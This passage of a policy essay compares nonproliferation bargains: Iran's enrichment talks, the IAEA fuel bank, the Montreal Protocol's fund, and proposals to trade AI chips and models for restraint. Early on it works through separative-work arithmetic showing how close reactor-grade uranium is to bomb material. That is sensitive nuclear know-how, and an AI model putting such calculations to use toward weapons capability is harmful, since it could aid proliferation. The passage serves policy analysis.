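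The same machines can enrich uranium past 5 percent. An operator who wants bomb material can feed the reactor-grade gas back in, with most of the enrichment work already done. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, the limit Iran accepted in 2015, the plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms. Reaching 90 percent requires removing only about 180 more.

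Engineers measure this effort in separative work units:

*W* = *P*·*V*(*x*ₚ) + *T*·*V*(*x*ₜ) − *F*·*V*(*x*₀), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

Here *P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and natural uranium, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, then 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly one bomb's worth, takes about 4,800 units. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, the plant has done 64 percent of that work. At 20 percent it has done 90 percent, and at 60 percent it has done 98 percent. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 4.5 percent fuel a year, which takes around 125,000 units to enrich. A plant just big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore make material for about 25 bombs a year.

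Inspectors can notice when a declared enrichment plant switches to making bomb material, but they can only report it. How much warning they give depends on the "breakout time", the time a state needs to make enough material for one bomb. A state that has learned to build centrifuges may also build a second plant in secret. For these reasons, suppliers have preferred that a state have no enrichment plant at all.

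### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start a reserve of reactor-grade uranium, on condition that governments add $100 million. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan added a small sum and provided the site. According to the IAEA, the initial pledges came to $150 million, meant to cover the reserve's costs until 2036.

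The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The last cylinders arrived in December 2019. The IAEA says the stock could power a large city for three years. The Diplomat (2019) put the number of power reactors worldwide at about 450, and the bank holds roughly 1 percent of what they use in a year.

A state can buy from the bank only in exceptional circumstances, when it can't get fuel from the market, another government or anyone else. It also needs a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the agency's board must have no open question about its compliance, a condition Iran doesn't meet. This condition makes sense for preventing the spread of weapons, but it excludes the states most likely to lose their suppliers for political reasons.

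Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, were suspicious of the idea. They feared that once fuel was guaranteed, suppliers would ask why anyone still needed an enrichment plant, and that their own rights under Article IV of the treaty would weaken. In 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board held up the plans for fuel guarantees, and eight members voted against a separate reserve that Russia had offered to hold at Angarsk in Siberia. When the board approved the IAEA's own bank in December 2010, no member voted against it, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The board had made clear that states could use the bank without giving up the right to enrich.

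This answered the objection, but it also removed the exchange, because a state now gets the guarantee whether or not it builds an enrichment plant. The bank can still reduce demand for such plants by making foreign fuel more reliable, though this is a much weaker tool than a promise not to build them.

According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operator says it has had no requests since 2019. That alone doesn't make the bank a failure, since it is meant as insurance. But most states with reactors had no plans to enrich anyway, and the commercial market has kept supplying them. The bank also stores uranium only as a gas compound, so a customer still needs a company willing to turn it into fuel rods for its particular reactor.

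Who owns a fuel reserve matters more than its size. Russia owns the Angarsk reserve and the United States has its own, so either government could decide not to ship. The IAEA owns the uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, but because the country is landlocked, the agency had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

A power reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can keep spare fuel on site, so an owner whose supplier stops delivering has time to look for another. Customers who lost access to AI models in June 2026 had no such reserve.

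### The United Arab Emirates says yes

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest success for this kind of trade. In 2008 its government published a policy that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing, and its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States made the promise legally binding. South Korean companies then built four reactors at Barakah, using technology that needed American export approval.

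In 2012 the Emirates' nuclear company signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including Russian, French and British-based firms, rather than rely on an American promise, so no single government could cut it off. Where several competing suppliers exist, buying from more than one is probably a better guarantee than any reserve.

The Emirates also gave up little by renouncing enrichment. They had no plant to dismantle, a small new one would have made fuel at above-market prices, and they had American military protection. Their leaders announced the policy before the agreement was signed, so it looked like their own decision rather than a condition they had submitted to. The clause that lets them reopen the deal if a neighbour gets better terms also protects their standing relative to other states in the region.

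Saudi Arabia may test that clause. President Trump announced a civilian nuclear agreement with the Saudis in 2026, but its details were not public, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by Grenada Chronicle as *Mike Waltz* (2026). If the agreement allows Saudi enrichment, the Emirates can ask for the same.

### Twenty years of offers to Iran

Iran was already building an enrichment plant when the offers began. An exile group revealed the site, at Natanz, in 2002, and Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend the work while they negotiated. In March 2005 Iran proposed to limit itself at first to about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans wanted it to have none. That August they offered help with power reactors, a guaranteed fuel supply with a five-year reserve in a third country, and better trade relations if Iran made a binding promise to give up enrichment for at least a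 decade.

In its written reply, Iran complained that the proposal offered absurdly little, called it an insult to the Iranian nation and demanded an apology. A bigger offer could have met the complaint about how little was offered, but not the complaint about the insult.

In June 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined the Europeans in a more generous proposal. It included new reactors, a five-year fuel reserve dedicated to Iran, a stake in an enrichment plant in Russia and the lifting of some trade restrictions. It also left open a return to enrichment once Iran had restored confidence. Iran refused to suspend enrichment first, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

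The 2009 offer was smaller and more practical. The United States had supplied Tehran with a research reactor in the 1960s. The reactor made medical isotopes, and it was running out of fuel, which was enriched to 20 percent. Under the proposed swap, Iran would send out 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel and return it about a year later. Iranian negotiators agreed in principle but then backed away, asking to exchange the uranium and fuel at the same time on Iranian soil. In February 2010 Iran began making 20 percent uranium itself. That May it agreed to a similar swap through Turkey and Brazil, but by then 1,200 kilograms was only about half of its stock, and the other powers rejected the deal.

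The 2015 agreement instead let Iran enrich uranium within strict limits. Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years, and for fifteen years it could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the product. In exchange, the other parties lifted sanctions. Each permitted centrifuge did just under one unit of separative work a year, so together they needed roughly a year to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The capacity Iran kept had almost no commercial value, because it could have supplied less than 4 percent of the fuel for a large power station.

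Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it. Iran began exceeding the limits in stages in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021.

Trump's second administration began with similar terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a proposal for a jointly run regional enrichment consortium. Iran could have enriched to a low level on its own soil for a period still to be agreed, but would have had to shut down its underground plants. It would have received sanctions relief only after showing "real commitment" to America's satisfaction. Meanwhile, American officials said publicly that Iran could not enrich at all. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected this position and asked who the Americans were to decide whether Iran should have enrichment. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites soon afterwards.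 Ynetnews' *US offered Iran investments worth tens of billions of dollars*, citing CNN, reported that around that time American officials discussed large investments and $6 billion in unfrozen assets, and that their one fixed condition was zero enrichment.

In Geneva on 26 February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment. According to Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Witkoff later told reporters that Iran had called this "an assault on our dignity". He took the answer as proof that the Iranians only wanted to enrich. Davenport, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, thinks he should have expected that answer, because Iran had always refused to sign away enrichment. She adds that nobody seems to have worked out how the fuel would be delivered, although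 American supply would need a cooperation agreement that Congress could block. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the offer.

Since then the two sides have argued mostly about how long a pause in enrichment would last. In April the Americans asked for a 20-year freeze and the Iranians offered a "single digit" number of years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). In June they signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Fighting resumed within weeks.

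Mediators have since proposed other terms. In late October, i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) relayed a report that China and Russia would act as guarantors. In November, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cited Al Arabiya on a plan from Qatar and Pakistan to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent again. But the talks had stalled by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the stockpile but not to send it abroad.

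### When a better offer makes people angrier

Two survey experiments tested whether material offers can backfire, as Iran's "dignity" reply suggests. Both concern sacred values, which the researchers define as things people say they would not trade for any benefit. In the earlier model, a person with such a value has a *k* above 1, so every extra dollar makes the deal less acceptable.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromise they were asked about, and 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees treated the issue as sacred. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace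 deal.

In one of the experiments with settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank, with no refugees coming to live in Israel. The sweetened deal added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the symbolic deal, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. This changed little in practice, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out, but it required the Palestinians to give up something sacred too.

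Among people who did not hold the issue sacred, the sweetener reduced opposition, as one would expect in ordinary bargaining. Among people who did, it increased anger and support for violent resistance. The symbolic concession instead cut the odds that students would report intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters, even though respondents did not think the deal any more likely to be carried out.

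These questions were hypothetical, though, and a settler loses nothing by turning down an imaginary hundred billion dollars. Some psychologists had already argued from laboratory studies that such values are "pseudosacred" and give way when the price is high enough. The settlers' and refugees' answers are still more informative than those of the American students in those studies, because the settlers and refugees had far more at stake.

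The Iranian study is closer to the fuel offer and its results are weaker. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online. Of these, 83 percent were men, most had university degrees and more than 40 percent lived abroad. The researchers asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran would give up its programme and hand its facilities to the UN, and Israel would do the same. Some respondents saw a version with $40 billion for Iran, and others saw one with new sanctions if Iran refused. Respondents rated on six-point scales how much they approved of the deal and how angry they thought Iranians would be.

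Fourteen percent held nuclear energy sacred and 13 percent held nuclear weapons sacred. Adding money or threats lowered approval and raised expected anger among the people who held energy sacred, but made no significant difference for weapons.

Three things weaken the result.

- Only 193 people held nuclear energy sacred, and the drop in their approval reaches significance only on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.04), which assumes in advance that approval can only fall. The rise in anger is firmer (*p* = 0.01).
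- The researchers found no significant difference between the money and the threat and combined them, so the paper does not show that money alone backfires.
- The contrast between energy and weapons is shaky. A direct test of whether the backfire differed between the two fell short of significance for anger (*p* = 0.07) and found nothing for approval (*p* = 0.55).

Neither $40 billion nor the threat of sanctions made the other 86 percent like the deal more, though either should have made accepting it look better. Perhaps they didn't take the sums seriously, or perhaps they cared about things the money didn't affect.

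Respondents also answered questions about giving up nuclear energy altogether, a much harsher demand than giving up enrichment and buying fuel. The study is still relevant to national standing, because respondents were more likely to say that Iran needs nuclear energy in order to be treated with respect than that it needs nuclear weapons for that purpose.

*Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), the team's first Iranian study, found signs of the same pattern in a sample of only 72. Members of the group have also studied sacred values in Indonesia and India, but replications by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence. Another limitation is that ordinary citizens don't negotiate treaties. The 2010 study found that Iranians with sacred values tended to be closer to the government than the rest, which makes this minority more important than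 its size suggests, but it does not show how the leaders themselves would respond.

### Other explanations for Iran's refusals

A government that wanted to be able to build a bomb would also refuse to give up enrichment, and would have good reason to cite dignity when it refused. There is substantial evidence that Iran wanted that ability. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003, according to American intelligence and the IAEA, and some related work continued until 2009. Its one nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel, yet by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

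The proposal that Iran brought to Geneva in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. Davenport reports that after a pause of several years, Iran wanted up to 30 cascades of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges to make fuel for the Tehran reactor and several others it planned to build. At about 170 machines per cascade and about six units of separative work per machine, those cascades would provide some 30,000 units a year. Fuel for the Tehran reactor takes fewer than 300, and the full capacity could make enough enriched uranium for six bombs a year. Iran also offered not to accumulate enriched gas and to accept broad inspections, and Davenport thinks the proposal was an opening bid. Still, a country that wanted enrichment only as a mark of equality would need far less capacity.

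Iran agreed in 2015 to keep only a tiny enrichment programme, and it kept to the agreement's limits until after the United States had left. American intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that it was not building a weapon. This is as consistent with a government that wanted recognition as with one that wanted only the option of building a bomb. The 2015 agreement doesn't show how much recognition mattered, because Iran also got relief from sanctions that were badly hurting its economy.

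Distrust of suppliers is the other main explanation, and Iran has a specific grievance. In the 1970s the shah's government lent France $1 billion toward Eurodif, a multinational enrichment plant in southern France, and acquired an indirect 10 percent share that entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government stopped its payments and cancelled its nuclear plans. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused, and the two countries disputed the loan until France settled in 1991 for about $1.6 billion, without ever supplying the uranium. Iran shares the blame because it broke off the arrangement first, but Iranian officials concluded that owning part of a plant abroad is of little use if the host government won't ship the uranium.

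Distrust explains well why Iran wanted the 2009 swap to happen simultaneously and on its own soil, and why free American fuel had little appeal eight years after Washington had abandoned the last deal. In remarks carried by Webindia123 in November 2026, Araghchi asked what good a deal would do if the other side broke it within two months and the fighting started again. But distrust of the West does not explain why Iran also declined to have Russia enrich its uranium in 2006, since it was relying on Russia to finish and fuel its power station. In the 2010 survey, too, the backfire remained after the researchers controlled for suspicion that the deal was misleading.

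These motives can reinforce one another. In the earlier model, a state accepts if *p*(*q* − *k*) ≥ 90, where *q* is the chance that the payment arrives. If *k* is 0.5 and delivery is certain, a payment of 180 is enough. If *k* is 0 and *q* is 0.4, the payment must be at least 225. If *k* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, no payment is enough. Free fuel raised *p* without raising *q* or lowering *k*.

Outside guarantors and an agreed right to enrich uranium to 3.67 percent would at least address the right issues. But Iran would keep working centrifuges, which is the main reason for Washington to refuse if Iran really wants a bomb.

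## The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. India and China stayed out at first because they thought the rules favored countries that had already industrialized. India had made a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This time richer countries changed the terms and offered to pay, and India and China both joined within five years.

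### Why India and China stayed out

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. They drift upward over years and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Industrial countries had emitted most of them.

Under the 1987 text, developed countries would freeze their use of five CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. A developing country could wait ten years before starting, as long as it used no more than 0.3 kilograms per person per year. After that it would have to halve its use too.

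Even with the delay, the ceilings would have stayed unequal. A rich country that used 1 kilogram per person in 1986 could go on using 0.5 kilograms indefinitely, while a developing country at the 0.3 limit would end up at 0.15, which is 70 percent less. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), a delegate from a developing country objected, probably based on this arithmetic, that poorer countries had to go 70 percent below the rich ones. The delegate also said that CFC quotas were already forcing these countries to turn investors away.

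By mid-1990 the 60 states that had joined accounted for over 90 percent of production and use of the controlled chemicals. But India and China, which had not joined, had about 2 billion people, many of whom would soon want a refrigerator. At 0.3 kilograms per person, the two countries would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in 1986. Rich countries could not protect their own ozone without India and China, which gave the two countries a strong bargaining position.

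### The London settlement

The members met in London in June 1990 and amended the protocol. Developed countries would stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and developing countries would have until 2010.

The members also set up the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into and developing countries draw on. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The extra money was mainly meant for India and China, though the text named no countries. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

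The Fund had to cover all "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears by complying. Contributions had to come on top of existing aid. At UNEP's preparatory talks a few months earlier, one delegation had wanted the money to come from the World Bank's existing resources.

A committee of seven donor countries and seven recipient countries runs the Fund. It decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the donors and a majority of the recipients. If all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group, so any four donors or any four recipients voting together can block it. The chair alternates each year between the two groups. Finland was the first chair, with Mexico as vice-chair.

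The settlement also tied recipients' duties to donors' payments. Article 5 of the amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on funding and technology transfer. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets a country that can't meet its limits because the help was inadequate notify the other members, who then can't start proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do.

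Technology transfer was the weakest part. A few companies held the patents on the substitutes, and one delegate said that rich countries could pass laws to stop exports of harmful technology but said they couldn't guarantee exports of harmless technology. The amendment only requires members to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms. Eight years later, a group studying the obstacles still had not fully agreed, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Report Of The Executive Committee* (1998).

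India's delegate told the London meeting that the 1987 text had "discriminated against developing countries" and that the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend that her government sign it, and China's delegate promised to do the same.

### How to calculate an incremental cost

The Fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs. HFCs don't harm ozone but they warm the climate, so governments added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. To convert a factory that makes household refrigerators, the Fund will pay up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC the factory uses in a year, of which at most $5.75 can go to higher running costs (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

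Suppose a factory makes a million refrigerators a year with 100 grams of HFC in each, or 100,000 kilograms in all. (The factory and its costs are invented, but the limits are real.) It switches to isobutane, which hardly warms the climate but is flammable. New filling machines, leak detectors and ventilation cost $800,000, but the factory was about to spend $100,000 on a replacement machine anyway, so its extra capital cost is $700,000. Safer electrical parts add 80 cents to each refrigerator and the cheaper gas saves 20 cents, so running costs rise by $600,000 a year. The formula for the grant, counting one year of running costs, is

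*G* = (1 − *f*) · min[*C* + min(*O*, 5.75*m*), 13.76*m*]

where *C* is the extra capital cost, *O* the extra running cost, *m* the kilograms of HFC and *f* the share of the factory that belongs to owners in rich countries, for which the Fund doesn't pay. The running costs hit their limit at $575,000. Adding the capital cost gives $1,275,000, or $12.75 per kilogram, which is under the overall limit. If foreigners own 15 percent, the grant is $1,083,750, about 83 percent of the extra cost.

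The committee has to guard against countries building factories in order to be paid for converting them, so for most recipients it excludes from funding any capacity added after 1 January 2020. Companies that make the chemicals can claim compensation for lost profits and displaced workers when they close a plant. The committee started discussing HFC costs in 2017 but did not adopt the main guidelines until December 2024.

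### What the Fund has achieved

China joined the treaty in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Each accepted the London amendment when it joined, though the amendment didn't take effect until August 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member state.

Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. They should finish phasing out HCFCs, which destroy less ozone and served as early substitutes, by 2030. By the end of 2025 the Fund had received pledges of $5.14 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, or about $110 million a year. It reports that 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption have been eliminated, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The world as a whole has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the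 Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

There has been cheating under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although every country had supposedly stopped making it. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Measurements of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, still don't match what governments report. In November 2026 the Protocol's members could agree only to encourage voluntary sharing of emissions data and ask for more analysis.

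Donors can also pay less. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* reported that the Trump administration proposed eliminating the American contribution in 2025, though a full withdrawal looked unlikely because it could hurt American businesses. In 2026 the treaty's expert panel estimated that recipients needed $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds.

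Some of that gap is reasonable. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), donors at the July talks objected that the panel had calculated cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual use, and that the previous round had far exceeded recipients' needs. The large leftover gives them some support. Still, equal votes let recipients reject a budget but not make donors approve a bigger one.

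### What persuaded India and China

The new terms came as one package, so the dates can't show how much each contributed. But two of the usual explanations, the ten-year delay and the ban on trade with non-members, were not enough on their own, because both were in the 1987 text and India and China still stayed out.

The trade ban may still have affected when China and India joined. Members had stopped importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and were due to stop exporting CFCs to them in January 1993. A ban on goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, was to follow. China had a growing appliance industry and India had its own CFC producers, so both stood to lose export markets. India joined about six months before the export ban began.

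The Kigali Amendment gives some evidence that the Protocol's trade ban wasn't decisive. The amendment's own ban on trading HFCs with non-members doesn't start until 2033, yet 173 parties have already ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that the Fund has approved plans in 91 countries. But governments know the ban is coming, and by 2016 they had also seen the Fund pay out for 25 years.

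The money mattered, since developing countries said they couldn't meet the deadlines without it. But the amount was small, at most $240 million over three years for all recipients together. It was enough because chemical companies were already developing substitutes, so a country could give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators. Without substitutes, a fund of that size would not have persuaded India or China to give up refrigeration. The early substitutes also did some harm, so the Fund now pays some factories to convert a second time.

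Equal voting is harder to assess. Several developing countries wanted a committee under the members' direct authority to run the Fund, while a major donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. The final arrangement included both, with the Bank managing projects under the committee's supervision. UNEP's account does not show that India would have refused without equal votes. But the donors seem to have regarded the whole arrangement as a real concession, because the same major donor insisted that it set no precedent for other negotiations.

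It probably also helped that several rich countries accepted that polluters should pay. A recipient could then treat the money as compensation for damage that others had caused, rather than as payment for accepting a lower rank. In terms of the earlier acceptance condition, the Fund raised *p*, the substitutes cut the cost of the limit, the common end point and equal votes reduced the loss of standing, and the polluter-pays argument kept *k* low.

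India refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepted the Montreal Protocol. Both treaties put it in a separate class, and it called both discriminatory. But the Montreal Protocol's classes, unlike the nuclear treaty's, were temporary after 1990 and favored poorer countries. Countries' status also didn't depend on how many CFCs they made, so India didn't need the right to keep making them to feel equal. The comparison can't show that status alone made the difference, because India also had to worry about China's nuclear weapons, and CFCs posed no similar military threat.

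### Which of these conditions AI shares

The leading AI states and companies have enough money to pay, but it is unclear which costs they would be covering. A refrigerator factory can produce invoices for its new machines, but nobody knows the value of what a country gives up when it agrees not to train a frontier model, and the country has every reason to put that value high. A fund could still cover costs that do have invoices, such as fees for access to foreign models or the price of chips for permitted uses. The sums would be much larger, though, since one large AI data centre can cost several times what the Multilateral Fund has spent since 1991.

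Trade restrictions are possible for AI because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and some proposals would deny chips to states that refuse the limits. Using someone else's model is only a partial substitute for building one. It gives a country most of the service, much as other refrigerants let countries keep their refrigerators without CFCs. But the provider controls a hosted model and could cut off access, while no foreign government can shut off refrigerators that run on isobutane.

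An AI fund could also give donor and recipient countries equal votes on its board. Donors would find this harder to accept, because a bad decision to share model weights or training methods could help someone build a dangerous system, not just waste money as a bad decision about a refrigerator factory would.

Fewer countries would also have leverage in an AI agreement. Any large country could damage the ozone layer by refusing to join the Montreal Protocol, so rich countries had to win over all of them. Only a few countries can come close to building a frontier model, so the leaders have less reason to make a generous offer to the rest.

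Compliance with limits on AI development is also harder to check. CFCs mix into the air, so scientists outside China could detect Chinese emissions, but training a model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

The biggest difference is prestige. Governments openly compete to lead in AI and treat it as a source of military and economic power, which they never did with refrigerants. An AI limit could copy the London approach by setting one ceiling for all states and giving those that are behind more time to reach it. But unless the leaders also came down to that ceiling, the states below it would still see them as a permanent upper class, which is what India objected to in 1968.

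## Chips for Peace and other plans to trade AI technology for restraint

Proposals for AI bargains draw much more on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than on the Montreal Protocol. In most of them, the states that control advanced chips and strong models would share them with states that accept limits and withhold them from the rest. The plans differ most in who would have to stop building frontier models. In some, only outsiders would have to, while in the strictest, the United States and China would too.

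### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from nonmembers.

Members would hold frontier models to common standards meant only to prevent global catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI agent or using a model to engineer a pathogen. Each state could decide for itself how to treat models without such dangerous capabilities. Governments would monitor the largest compute suppliers to find out who was training large models.

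Benefit sharing would oblige the states that gain most from AI to pay for programmes that help the others, especially members in the Global South. A recipient might choose subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, support for building its own expertise, or cash. O'Keefe wanted recipients to say which offers would attract them and to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

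To keep high-risk systems from nonmembers, the club would make developers guard their model weights against theft. Members would also jointly control exports of chips, chipmaking machines, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models. O'Keefe compares the early stage to COCOM, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The allies had the means to impose such controls in 2024, when they accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips.

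A developing country without a frontier developer would give up little by joining, though it could no longer attract developers with lax rules or pass chips on to nonmembers. The United States would give up money, technology and some of its freedom to set export rules alone, since O'Keefe wanted procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it the chips and software.

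Any member could build a frontier model that met the standards, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. India or Brazil could therefore join without giving up the right to build one. In practice, the leading companies were American, and O'Keefe expected the most influential members to police the others with their own intelligence and law enforcement. The sharp division is between members and nonmembers. China has the most reason to resent that division, and its restraint matters most to the plan. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join.

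### Harder and softer versions

Three months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more confrontational version in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's "entente" is a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the benefits. The coalition would not slow its own AI development, so the plan asks for restraint only from its adversaries.

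In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether states enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", exporters would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not passed this check. The rule would affect less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

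A state that passed would be allowed to buy chips rather than given them, so the agreement would cost providers almost nothing. The leverage might also last longer than a nuclear supplier's. A reactor runs for decades, but newer chips overtake older ones within a few years, so a state that lost access would soon fall behind. Belfield presents the plan as an improvement even for China, because the American export controls in force since October 2022 offered no way to earn access back. Belfield concedes that states could object, as they did to the nuclear treaty, that the plan unfairly divides them into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Big chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it too.

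*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes broader trade restrictions. An international body would certify countries rather than companies or data centres, roughly as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in goods containing CFCs worked on the same principle. The AI ban would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but it would be very hard to prove that nobody used an uncertified AI model to design a shirt or write an invoice.

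These plans all let someone keep advancing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject that in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and list Amodei's essay among the plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless its makers first learn how to control it. Their draft treaty would stop everyone from advancing AI, possibly for decades.

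The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴, states ban training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

Some 2025 models had already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and members could keep buying chips, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and using sanctions if that fails. Nonmembers would get no AI chips.

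The draft sets the same limit for every state, as the Montreal Protocol did with its end point of zero CFCs, though the protocol gave developing countries longer to reach it. The equal limit removes one reason for states to resent their standing, but the draft creates another by giving them unequal power to set policy. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the decisions, and either country could veto anything. The council could add members, but a state that the two countries left out would have to let their inspectors approve its training runs and would have no vote on the rules.

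### When sharing knowledge keeps a rival out of the race

A leader that shares technology might persuade a rival to stop, or might help it catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper, use a game between two states to work out when a sharing bargain can hold. The game lasts for an unknown number of periods. In each one:

1. Both states decide whether to pay for AI research.
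2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a fixed chance of being the breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. The state that makes it gains a permanent benefit, the other bears a permanent cost, and the game ends.
4. If there is no breakthrough, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

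Ordinary discoveries bring a benefit in every later period. If both states have a discovery, they split the benefit, and if only the leader has it, the leader keeps the whole benefit. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

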